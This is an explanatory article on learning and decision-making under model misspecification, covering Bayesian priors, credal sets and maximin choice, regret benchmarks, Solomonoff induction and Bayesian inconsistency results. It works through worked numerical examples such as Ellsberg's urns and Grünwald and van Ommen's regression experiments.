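# Learning under model misspecification: Bayesian priors, sets of probabilities and worst-case guarantees

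## Learning and deciding when the model may be wrong

Learning under model misspecification is the problem of how to predict and act when none of the available models describes the world exactly. Researchers in statistics, decision theory and machine learning study it, and they disagree about what a learner should do when all its models may be false. Bayesians assign probabilities to a set of models, revise them as data arrive and act on the resulting average. Others, in an older rival tradition, leave some probabilities unspecified and look for choices that give acceptable results even in the worst case they still consider possible. More recent work, chiefly infra-Bayesianism (a theory by the mathematicians Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel), combines learning with worst-case choice by using data to narrow down the bad cases the learner has to guard against.

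The approaches all address problems that run in rounds. In each round the learner picks an action, observes an outcome, receives a reward that depends on both, and updates its view of the world. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history of actions and outcomes. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner chooses one of several slot machines to play each round. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a more practical example, in which a program sets the durations of a city's traffic lights each day and then measures the traffic. Events around the city change the traffic from day to day, and yesterday's settings may alter drivers' habits, so a given setting has no fixed probability distribution over results.

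### Model classes and misspecification

A learner cannot consider every possible world, so it starts from a model class, the set of hypotheses about the environment that it considers. Each hypothesis gives a probability to every possible run of observations. The probability that it gives to the observations that actually came is its likelihood. The prior is the set of probabilities that the learner gives its hypotheses before seeing data, and the posterior is the set it gives them afterwards. Bayes' rule links the two:

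P(h | data) = P(h) × P(data | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(data | h′),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h′ in the class.

Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads half the time or that it lands heads 80% of the time, and gives each a prior probability of one half. After one head, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.25 and 0.40, and dividing these by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.38 and 0.62. The learner's probability of heads on the next toss rises from 0.65 to about 0.68.

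Because the rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, a hypothesis with prior probability zero always has posterior probability zero. Data can only shift probability among hypotheses in the model class. A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is in that class and misspecified if it is not. The problem above is realizable if the coin lands heads 80% of the time, but misspecified if it lands heads 60% of the time or if each toss depends on the last one. The arithmetic is the same in the misspecified case, so the posteriors still sum to 1, and one of them may well approach 1.

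In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa argue that misspecification is the normal condition for complex environments. A world that contains the learner, and perhaps other agents more complex than the learner, takes more computation to describe exactly than the learner has. They suggest that a learner that cannot learn the whole environment may still learn some property of it, such as "every other bit is a 0".

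### Uncertainty without a single probability

Misspecification concerns hypotheses missing from the class. A separate problem, now called Knightian uncertainty, is that a learner may have no grounds to assign a single probability, even when it can list every possibility. *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) traces the idea to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the decision maker knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where she does not.

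Many theorists doubted that such a category was needed. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven postulates behaves as if she had one probability distribution and maximized expected utility under it. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) replied with examples of choices that many reasonable people make but that don't maximize expected utility under any probability distribution. The simpler of his two examples uses two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the decision maker doesn't know the mix in the other. Each bet specifies an urn and a colour, and pays $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour and nothing otherwise.

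Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to bet on red from the known urn rather than the unknown one, and they had the same preference when betting on black. If they had a single probability for each event, the first preference would imply that red from the unknown urn has a probability below one half, and the second would imply the same of black. The two probabilities would then sum to less than 1, although every ball in the urn is red or black.

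This was weak evidence of how common the pattern is. Moscati reports that the respondents were people at the seminars where Ellsberg presented the paper, that the bets were hypothetical, and that the answers varied. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, tended to violate them, felt guilty and went back to his analysis. Savage violated his own axioms and stood by the choice. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which Ellsberg thought no less reasonable. The case matters because some people who understood the axioms looked at the conflict and kept their preferences, though this does not prove them right. A learner that puts even odds on the unknown urn is also consistent, and has no preference between the urns.

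### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, all treated as admissible. For an urn with two colours it is just an interval of possible red shares. Suppose that the red share q of the unknown urn lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A $100 bet on red has an expected value of 100q, which ranges from 30 to 70. The lower expectation is the smallest expected value of a quantity over the credal set:

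lower expectation of f = min over P in K of E_P[f],

with K for the credal set. The lower expectation of the bet on red is therefore 100 × 0.3 = 30 dollars. For black it is 100 × (1 − 0.7), again 30. The known urn has a one-point set, q = 0.5, and each bet on it is worth 50. Someone who ranks bets by lower expectation prefers the known urn for both colours, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did. The two bets on the unknown urn are worth 60 together although one of them is sure to pay 100. Lower expectations need not add up in the way that expectations do.

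The maximin rule is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation, which is the option's minimum expected value over the set of probabilities. Decision theorists have derived the rule from axioms about preferences, much as Savage derived expected utility. Moscati notes that Ellsberg considered a cruder explanation, that people compare only the worst outcome of each bet, but dropped it because every bet on either urn can pay zero, so such a rule would rank the urns equally.

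The maximin rule turns a credal set into a decision, but the choice of the set needs its own justification, as the choice of a prior does. The description of the unknown urn does not give the numbers 0.3 and 0.7. Taken literally, it allows any share of red balls from 0 to 1, so a bet on red has a lower expectation of zero. If the learner finds out that the urn holds at most 25 red balls, the interval shrinks to between 0 and 0.25, and the lower expectation stays at zero for red and rises to 75 for black. Kosoy works through the same urns but leaves the width of the interval open, so an interval from ½ − t to ½ + t gives either bet a lower expectation of 100(½ − t).

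Requiring the set to be convex does not change the minimum under this rule. If the only candidates were an urn with 30 red balls and an urn with 70, adding the mixtures in between would leave the minimum at 30, because the value of a bet is linear in q and is therefore lowest at an end of the interval. Closedness means that the set includes its limits, so some distribution in it attains the minimum.

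It often helps to think of the minimum as a move in a game where the learner picks an action and an opponent, called Nature, picks a distribution from the credal set. Nature is a real opponent when the learner plays against a person, but in a decision under Knightian uncertainty, Kosoy points out, it is only a mathematical way to express caution about the part of the uncertainty that the learner cannot quantify.

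The learner can also do better in this game by randomizing. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn. It then wins with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for every q, so the randomized bet has a lower expectation of 50, compared with 30 for a bet on either colour alone. This works only if Nature must choose the urn without seeing the coin. A Bayesian gains nothing from the toss, because under a single distribution some action already has the highest expected reward.

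### Regret and what it is measured against

Total reward is a poor measure of learning, because some environments give little reward whatever the learner does. Learning theorists instead use regret, the shortfall of a learner's total reward from a stated benchmark. Three benchmarks are common, and low regret means something different for each.

The most natural one is the reward of the best policy for the true environment. In a bandit whose arms each pay out from a fixed distribution, that policy pulls the best arm every time, and regret over N rounds is

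N × (expected reward of the best arm) − (expected total reward of the learner).

When payoffs may change arbitrarily between rounds, perhaps in response to the learner's actions, this benchmark is too demanding. Best-fixed-strategy regret is what the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned against the payoffs the environment actually set, minus what the learner earned. This is a modest standard, because a strategy that changed with the environment might have done far better than any fixed one. When payoff distributions are fixed, it amounts to the same goal as the first benchmark.

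Even this modest standard can be out of reach. In the traffic problem there are infinitely many settings, and a small change in one light may have a large effect, so that results for the settings tried reveal little about how an untried one would have done. Kosoy therefore uses a third benchmark. Maximin regret is measured against the reward that knowing the true credal set would guarantee. Let K(a) be the credal set of outcomes for action a. The benchmark is

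N × max over a of min over P in K(a) of E_P[reward],

and from it one subtracts the smallest expected total that the learner's policy can earn against any behaviour of Nature that the sets allow. In a toy version of the city, the expected number of trips that residents make to the beach and the cinema together is steady, while the split between the two destinations swings unpredictably. The benchmark is the light setting that does best under the worst split. A learner that does not know the total can treat each candidate assignment of credal sets to actions as a hypothesis and learn among them. If every credal set holds just one distribution, maximin regret becomes regret against the best policy for the true environment.

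For important classes of problem, theorists have proved bounds on all three kinds of regret that grow roughly as the square root of N, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. The average shortfall per round therefore tends to zero. Over 10,000 rounds, for example, √N is 100, or one hundredth per round. Similar growth rates alone do not show that the three guarantees are about equally good.

Suppose that in each round the learner chooses between a $100 bet on red and a sure $40. Whoever fills the urn may choose any red share from 0.3 to 0.7 each round. The expected payoff of betting on red could be as low as $30, so a learner that knows the credal set takes the $40. Over 10,000 rounds it collects $400,000, and its maximin regret is zero. Now suppose the red share is 0.7 in every round. The best policy is then to bet on red every time, which has an expected payoff of $700,000. A second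 learner whose regret against this policy is 100√N dollars over N rounds expects $10,000 less, or $690,000. That is $290,000 more than the first learner collects, although the first learner has the smaller regret against its own benchmark.

A regret bound can also be weaker than the maximin guarantee. A bound against the best arm usually requires payoff distributions to stay fixed, so it no longer holds if the person filling the urn starts to vary the mix. The maximin guarantee of $40 a round still holds under any variation the rules allow. Readers learn little from a regret bound unless they know its benchmark and the conditions under which it holds.

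### A sequence of bits

These differences appear even in a small prediction problem. A learner sees one bit per round. Before each bit appears, the learner predicts 0 or 1, earning 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its predictions don't affect the bits. Every even-numbered bit is 1. The odd-numbered bits are all 0, but they follow no rule known to the learner. Counting from one, the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

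Whether the problem is realizable depends on the learner's model class. If the class contains only coins with a fixed bias, the problem is misspecified, because no such coin alternates without fail. Adding the hypothesis "odd bits are 0, even bits are 1" makes the problem realizable. A credal set can specify only part of the pattern, by requiring each even-numbered bit to be 1 with probability 1 while letting each odd-numbered bit be 1 with any probability between 0 and 1. That probability may differ between odd rounds and may depend on earlier bits. The true sequence satisfies this description, as do many others.

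The best policy for the true environment predicts 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and earns N over N rounds. Computing best-fixed-strategy regret also requires choosing which strategies to compare against. A short list might contain only "always predict 0" and "always predict 1". A longer list could include strategies that treat odd and even rounds differently, and only this list would contain the best policy for this sequence.

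## The case for committing to a prior

Bayesians argue that anyone whose choices are consistent already behaves as if she had a prior. They also point to theorems about how well a Bayesian learner predicts, one of which holds even when all the learner's hypotheses are false.

### Consistency and dominance

The oldest argument is about betting. In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti considered a person who names a price for every bet and will either buy or sell at that price. Suppose she sets a price of $30 on a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from Ellsberg's unknown urn is red, and $30 on the same bet for black. An opponent who buys both pays her $60 and collects $100 whichever colour comes up, so she loses $40. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way. She is safe from Dutch books exactly when her prices follow the laws of probability, which here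 means that the two prices sum to $100. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to learning. If she plans to revise her prices by any rule other than Bayes' rule, an opponent can also guarantee her a loss by making some bets before the data arrive and some after.

The weak point of the Dutch book argument is its assumption that a person buys and sells a bet at the same price. A person who buys either bet at $30 but sells only at $70 has no single probability for red, and no opponent can build a Dutch book from these two bets. Savage's postulates avoid the problem because they concern preferences rather than prices. The most disputed of them, the sure-thing principle, requires that a choice between two options not depend on what happens in cases where both give the same result. Bayesians who find this principle compelling regard the Ellsberg pattern as a mistake to correct.

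The statistician Abraham Wald arrived at priors without assuming any axioms about belief. He judged a decision rule by its expected loss in each possible state of the world. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Wald proved that, under regularity conditions, every undominated rule is either the Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of such rules.

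Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, either 30 or 70 of them red and the rest black. The options are a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, the same bet on black, and a sure $40. The bet on red has an expected value of $30 if the urn holds 30 red balls and $70 if it holds 70, and the bet on black has the reverse. Someone who compares only these three options by their worst case takes the $40. But tossing a fair coin to choose the colour has an expected value of $50 in both cases, so it dominates the $40. Someone who maximises expected value would not take the $40 under any prior. If p is the probability that the urn holds 70 red balls, the bet on red is worth 30 + 40p dollars and the bet on black is worth 70 − 40p, and the larger of the two is at least 50 for every p.

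With finitely many states, the proof is geometric. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in each state. Randomizing between two rules gives the points on the line segment between them, so the set of points is convex. An undominated rule lies on the set's lower boundary, where a straight line (or, with more than two states, a plane) touches the set from below. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of the states, which are the prior. With infinitely many states, an undominated rule may be only a limit of Bayes rules. For example, the sample average is undominated under squared error as an estimate of the centre of a bell curve, but it is the limit of Bayes rules for wider and wider priors, not a Bayes rule itself.

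Wald's theorem gives little help in choosing the prior. A rule that ignores all data and always estimates a coin's bias as one half is undominated, because no other rule beats it when the bias is one half. The theorem also covers only the states on the list, so an undominated rule may do badly in a state that nobody listed. Nor is the theorem an argument against caution in itself, since the coin toss above has the highest lower expectation and is also a Bayes choice for even odds on the two urns.

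### A bound that needs no true model

A stronger reason to commit to a prior comes from prediction. Suppose that in each round the learner gives probabilities to the possible outcomes, and that its log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Probabilities multiply from round to round, so the losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave in advance to the whole sequence. For a Bayesian this probability is a mixture over hypotheses,

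P(x) = Σ w_i P_i(x) ≥ w_k P_k(x),

where w_i is the prior weight of hypothesis i and k is any one hypothesis. The inequality holds because none of the other terms is negative. Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

−ln P(x) ≤ −ln P_k(x) + ln(1/w_k).

The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis k by at most ln(1/w_k), however long the sequence runs. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses the excess over the best of them is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9, for all time. The derivation assumes nothing about where the data came from. It holds on every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary who knows the learner's program, and it does not require any hypothesis to be true. (Algorithms that compete with experts, the subject of a later section, give similar guarantees for other kinds of loss.)

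The bound only partly answers the objection that updating is pointless when every model is false. If the best hypothesis in the class predicts poorly, the learner may predict just as poorly. The bound also covers only the observations that occurred. When the learner's actions affect what it observes, it can predict almost as well as its best hypothesis and still miss rewards that other actions would have brought.

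The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … from the previous section illustrates the bound. Suppose a Bayesian learner has five hypotheses: a fair coin with prior weight 1/2, and the four sequences that repeat every two rounds (all zeros, all ones, 0101… and 1010…) with weight 1/8 each. In each of the first two rounds, the learner gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so it may guess wrong. After it sees 0 and 1, only the coin and the true pattern remain, each with posterior probability 1/2, so it gives the next 0 a probability of 0.75. From then on it always predicts correctly. It earns at least N − 2 over N rounds, or 9,998 out of 10,000, and its average reward approaches 1. Its total log loss approaches ln 8, about 2.1, which is the most the bound allows when a hypothesis of weight 1/8 makes no errors.

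### What depends on the truth being in the class

Other guarantees do depend on the true distribution. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if a learner gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true distribution, its predictions merge with the truth. This means that as data accumulate, the largest difference between the learner's probability and the true probability, taken over all future events however remote, tends to zero with probability one. A prior that gives positive weight to the true hypothesis satisfies their condition.

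A prior spread over a continuum does not guarantee that the learner's predictions about the infinite future will merge with the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the learner has a uniform prior over all biases from 0 to 1. The learner's probability of heads on the next toss approaches 0.6. But the learner always gives probability zero to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.6, which is certain to happen, so its predictions about the infinite future never merge with the truth.

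For a learner that acts, the corresponding theorem concerns regret. A class of environments is learnable if there are policies whose regret, averaged over the learner's lifetime, tends to zero in every environment of the class as that lifetime grows. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* sets out the proof that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable countable class, provided the prior gives each member positive weight. The Bayes-optimal policy minimizes the prior-weighted average of regrets. Some policy's regret tends to zero in every environment, so this minimum does too. Regret is never negative, so the regret in an environment of weight w is at most the average divided by w (100 times the average for a weight of 0.01), and therefore also tends to zero.

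Some classes of environments are not learnable. If action A leads to permanent reward in one environment and permanent loss in another, and action B does the reverse, no policy can have low regret in both. The theorem does not apply to such a class, whatever the prior.

It also does not apply when the true environment is missing from the learner's class. In an example from the same essay, one action always carries a smaller penalty than the other, and neither affects what the learner observes. But the class includes hypotheses on which taking the action with the larger penalty later brings a long run of good observations. The observations contain a message in Morse code promising this reward. When the reward fails to arrive, a new message promises one at a later date. If the prior favours honest messages strongly enough over false ones, the Bayes-optimal learner keeps taking the action with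 the larger penalty for a substantial part of its lifetime. The class is learnable and the prior excludes none of its members, but none of them is an environment that repeatedly makes false promises. This prior is contrived, and a more natural one might avoid the failure. Still, optimality under a prior gives no general protection when the true environment is outside the class.

### Enlarging the class

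Many applied Bayesians respond that a model class is provisional. George Box, who said that all models are wrong, used Bayes' rule to estimate quantities within a model and then criticized the model by comparing its predictions with the data. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended this practice in 2013, arguing that such checks are central to good Bayesian statistics even though they are not Bayesian updates.

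An analyst whose class contains only coins of fixed bias sees 1,000 bits of the alternating sequence. The posterior concentrates near a bias of one half. A fair coin would switch between 0 and 1 about 500 times in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 16, but the data switch 999 times. The analyst therefore rejects the class and adds hypotheses in which each bit depends on the one before. This works well if someone thinks to count the switches. Counting ones would not have revealed the problem, because the data contain 500 ones, the number expected from a fair coin. The coherence arguments also don't cover this step, because a learner that changes its class after seeing the data is no longer updating its original prior.

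The alternative is to start with a class so broad that it should never need enlarging. In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over everything a computer program can predict, with more weight on shorter programs. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue for this method, Solomonoff induction, as a general account of inductive reasoning. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if its predictions converge to the correct ones on all computable patterns, and Solomonoff's mixture meets this standard. A hypothesis whose shortest program has k bits gets a weight of about 2^−k, so the log-loss bound becomes k ln 2 plus a constant. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong bits sum to at most about 69 plus a constant, however long the sequence runs. The constant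 depends on the programming language used to measure length and may matter a good deal over a short run of data.

However, no computer can run the predictor exactly. No program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else, as Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. Solomonoff's class therefore also includes semimeasures, defective distributions that may lose some probability each time the sequence grows by a bit. A program can approximate the resulting predictions ever more closely, but it cannot calculate how large the remaining error is. The predictor is also more complex than any computable hypothesis in its class.

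### Predicting only the regular bits

Even a universal prior can be misspecified, because a sequence may follow a simple rule in some places and no program in others. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) considered sequences in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A classifier faces the same situation when a simple rule links images of letters to their labels but nobody can describe how the images arise.

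The log-loss bound does not directly show that the predictor learns to predict the even bits in this case. The hypothesis "odd bits are fair coin tosses, even bits repeat them" is in Solomonoff's class, so the predictor's total loss over all the bits exceeds the hypothesis's by at most a constant. But the predictor might do better than the hypothesis on the odd bits and offset that gain by repeatedly mispredicting the even ones.

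Lattimore and colleagues proved that this does not happen in the long run if one normalizes the predictor by rescaling its probabilities of 0 and 1 to sum to 1. Without normalization, the predictor assigns some probability to the sequence ending. They constructed a sequence of repeated bits on which this probability does not tend to 0, so the probability of the correct even bit does not converge to 1. The normalized predictor's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 wherever a computable rule makes a prediction, as long as the rule gives an answer for every history (which may be "no prediction") and is never wrong on the sequence. If the odd bits of the running example followed no program, a learner using the normalized predictor would therefore still mispredict only finitely many even bits, and its average reward would in the limit be at least one half.

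The 2011 proof relied on a result that its authors had received only in private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of that result and gave a new proof that also shows how fast the errors shrink. Where the rule applies, the squared probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong bits have a finite sum, although the upper bound on that sum grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule. For some rules, the sum of the unsquared probabilities grows without limit, though very slowly. Classification is easier, and for rules that run within a fixed time limit the bound on the sum of squares is only polynomial in program length. Solomonoff induction thus learns a regularity inside an unpredictable sequence, but perhaps much later than a learner that had the rule as a separate hypothesis.

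Noisy rules are harder. Suppose each even bit is 1 with a fixed probability, independently of all other bits, and the odd bits are again arbitrary. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether Solomonoff's predictions for the even bits converge to that probability. This is still unknown, although the predictions of a more powerful predictor, described below, do converge to it.

### Learners that model each other

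Misspecification is especially hard to avoid when the environment contains another learner. Suppose Alice and Bob play a repeated game, and each has a prior over a class of strategies that the other might use. If Alice's best reply to her prior is not in Bob's class, Bob's problem is misspecified. Enlarging Bob's class may not help, because it also changes his best reply, which may now be missing from Alice's class. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a broad class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who use that class. This matters because, as the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993, Bayesian players in a known repeated game converge to approximate equilibrium if each gives the others' actual strategies positive probability. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a little by switching strategies.

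Small classes can have this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains the strategy "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever" for every t, plus the version with no round limit. A Bayesian with any prior over this class cooperates until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defects. This behaviour is itself a strategy in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, destroys the property because the best reply is no longer in the class.

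Leike and colleagues obtained a much broader class, the strategies that programs can compute with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. Self-reference would normally lead to contradiction, because a program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. In this example, it answers by a fair coin toss, so the program outputs 1 half the time and both answers are consistent. The class includes every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal replies to a wide range of priors over the class itself.

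This does not guarantee good play when the players must also learn the game. If some moves can do permanent damage, a Bayes-optimal player may forever avoid a move that its prior wrongly treats as harmful, and so never discover the mistake. Leike and colleagues proved that players converge to approximate equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random from the posterior and following its best policy for a while. That equilibrium may still be a poor result. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that two such players need not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

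Researchers disagree about whether this solves the problem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and claim to provide one. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, cite this work but write that the problem "remains open despite some recent progress". They may disagree partly about what counts as a natural class. The players must all use the same oracle, which settles in advance how their beliefs about each other fit together, and a computer can approximate such an oracle only in the limit. The results show that mutually consistent priors over a rich class exist, but not how two separately built learners running on ordinary computers could find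 them.

The same device helps with noisy bits. Kusum built a Solomonoff-style predictor from programs with access to a reflective oracle. The predictor's class contains every hypothesis computable from its own predictions. For a rule about the even bits, the class therefore contains a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor on odd bits. This hypothesis and the predictor have identical losses on the odd bits, so the predictor's gains there can no longer offset its errors on the even bits, and the log-loss bound applies to the even bits alone. The predictions for the even bits therefore converge to the right probability with probability one.

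Kusum's theorem also covers rules that only restrict the next bit's probability to an interval. If the description of the rule and the predictor's fixed constant total 100 bits, the expected number of predictions more than 0.1 outside the interval is at most about 3,500, for any process that obeys the rule. A single prior can thus learn a partial description of the world, even if the rest of the world follows no hypothesis in the class. The proof does not carry over to Solomonoff's original predictor, because a hypothesis that copies some of that predictor's predictions and replaces others need not belong to the predictor's class.

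## Bayesian updating when every model is wrong

Statisticians rarely use a class of models as broad as Solomonoff's. Most of their models have a few parameters and are false in ways they already know about. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, and several theorems describe how it behaves as data accumulate. The posterior usually concentrates on the models in the class that are closest to the truth, but "closest" has a technical meaning that may not suit the learner's task.

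### Convergence to the closest model

Suppose a learner compares two hypotheses, P and Q, about observations that really come from a distribution T. Each observation x multiplies the odds of P against Q by P(x)/Q(x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so after n observations

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln(P(x_i)/Q(x_i)).

If the observations are independent draws from T, the average term in this sum approaches its expected value under T. That value depends on how far each hypothesis is from T. The KL divergence,

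D(T‖P) = E_T[ln(T(x)/P(x))],

is the expected log-likelihood lost by using P when T is true. It is zero if P equals T and positive otherwise. Subtracting D(T‖P) from D(T‖Q) cancels T(x) and leaves the expected value of ln(P(x)/Q(x)). The log odds therefore grow by about D(T‖Q) − D(T‖P) per observation, and the odds grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. The argument does not require either hypothesis to be true.

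Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to classes with infinitely many parameters. How fast the posterior converges in these classes depends on the size of the class and on how much prior probability lies near the closest hypotheses.

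Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time. The KL divergence from the truth is about 0.087 for the first and 0.223 for the second, so the log odds move towards 0.3 by about 0.136 per toss on average. After 50 heads and 50 tails, a learner that began with even odds has odds of about 800,000 to 1 in favour of 0.3. After 500 of each, the odds are about 10^59 to 1. The learner is then practically certain of a false hypothesis, and it gives heads a probability of 0.3 although half the tosses were heads. A posterior near 1 is no evidence that a hypothesis is true, because Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other.

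The closest hypothesis may also be the wrong one to act on. Suppose the coin in the same example lands heads 55% of the time. The hypothesis 0.3 is slightly closer in KL divergence than 0.8, with an expected log loss of 0.823 per toss against 0.847. The learner therefore eventually becomes almost certain of 0.3 and predicts tails every time, which is correct 45% of the time. Using 0.8, it would predict heads and be correct 55% of the time. Log loss heavily penalizes 0.8 for giving tails a probability of only 0.2, but that penalty is irrelevant to someone who just wants to guess the next toss. This conflict cannot arise when the class contains the true distribution, because acting on the true distribution gives the best expected result for every task.

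If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which a coin is fair but the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.8 by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 tosses, the two counts differ by at least 100 about a third of the time, which corresponds to odds of 10^60 or more for one of the hypotheses. But the difference keeps returning to zero, so the learner becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, later almost certain of the other, and so on forever. Berk also gave an example in which the posterior does not converge to any distribution over the closest hypotheses.

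Many ordinary models avoid this problem. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions for convergence to a single hypothesis without assuming that the model is true. It shows that this convergence holds under mild assumptions for exponential models, which include the model of a coin with unknown bias.

Even when one hypothesis is closest to the truth, a learner whose hypotheses are all false may need more data to find it. Suppose the hypotheses are again 0.2 and 0.8. If the coin really lands heads 80% of the time, the probability that at least half of 50 tosses are tails, so that 0.2 fits them at least as well as 0.8, is about two in a million. If it lands heads 60% of the time, 0.8 is still the closer hypothesis, but that probability rises to about one in ten. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that in a large class, this slower separation means many bad hypotheses can fit the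 data better than the closest one for a while.

### Credible intervals of the wrong width

A posterior is also supposed to show how uncertain the learner should be. A 95% credible interval is a range to which the posterior gives a probability of 0.95. Under standard conditions, with a correct model and plenty of data, the interval also contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in 2012 that that proportion may not be close to 95% when the model is misspecified (explained in Wu and Martin, 2020, *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*).

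For a model with one parameter θ, let θ* be the value closest to the truth in KL divergence. Two quantities matter, both computed at θ* and averaged over the true distribution. V is minus the second derivative of ln p_θ(x) with respect to θ, and Λ is the square of the first derivative. For large n, the posterior is approximately a bell curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with

posterior variance ≈ 1/(nV).

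But the estimate itself varies from sample to sample, with

sampling variance ≈ Λ/(nV²).

If the model is correct, Λ equals V and the two variances agree. If the model is false, they may differ by any factor.

Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of some measurements and assumes their variance is 1 when it is 4. Then V = 1 and Λ = 4. The 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 2/√n. The interval therefore contains the true mean in only about 67% of samples. If the true variance is 100, this falls to about 16%. If the true variance is 1/4, the interval is wider than necessary and almost always contains the true mean.

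More data do not help, because both variances shrink at the same rate. The estimate still converges to the true mean in this example, so only the stated uncertainty is wrong. Estimating the variance along with the mean would solve the problem here. In a regression where the noise varies with the inputs, estimating a single noise variance may not be enough.

### Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments

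The shorter journal version of the same paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), contains experiments in which this kind of uneven noise spoils the predictions themselves. The task was to predict an output Y from up to 50 inputs. For each data point, a simulated fair coin decided between two cases. In one case, all the inputs and the output were exactly 0. In the other, the program drew each input from a standard bell curve and set

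Y = 0.1 × (X1 + X2 + X3 + X4) + noise,

where the noise had a variance of 1/20. The remaining 46 inputs had no effect on Y.

The learner averaged over 51 linear models, where model k used the first k inputs, for k from 0 to 50. It had standard priors on their coefficients and noise variance, and a prior over the models that favoured those with fewer inputs. The false assumption was that the noise variance is the same at all inputs. It was 0 at the "easy" points, where all the inputs and the output were 0, and 1/20 elsewhere. The class included the correct linear function. The model with four inputs, coefficients of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1/40 was the closest to the truth in KL divergence. It also had the lowest possible expected squared error, which equalled its noise variance.

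In averages over 30 runs, the posterior nevertheless moved to models with many irrelevant inputs, and to more complex ones as the sample grew. Until there were about 100 data points, the learner's expected squared error was roughly 0.075, about three times the best model's. Always predicting 0 would have given an error of 0.045. The learner was also overconfident, since it predicted a smaller squared error than it actually had. It recovered only with much larger samples.

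In a control experiment where every point came from the linear rule with a noise variance of 1/40, the Bayesian learner did very well on all these measures. Allowing up to 100 inputs instead of 50 made almost no difference there, but it greatly delayed the recovery when the noise was uneven.

In a simpler version, the inputs were polynomials of a single number between −1 and 1, and the correct prediction was always 0. About half the points were again exactly at zero, so they lay on the curve that the learner was supposed to find. After 100 points, the learner had fitted a curve that strayed far from 0. Oddly, when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, the same method predicted very well from the remaining half of the data.

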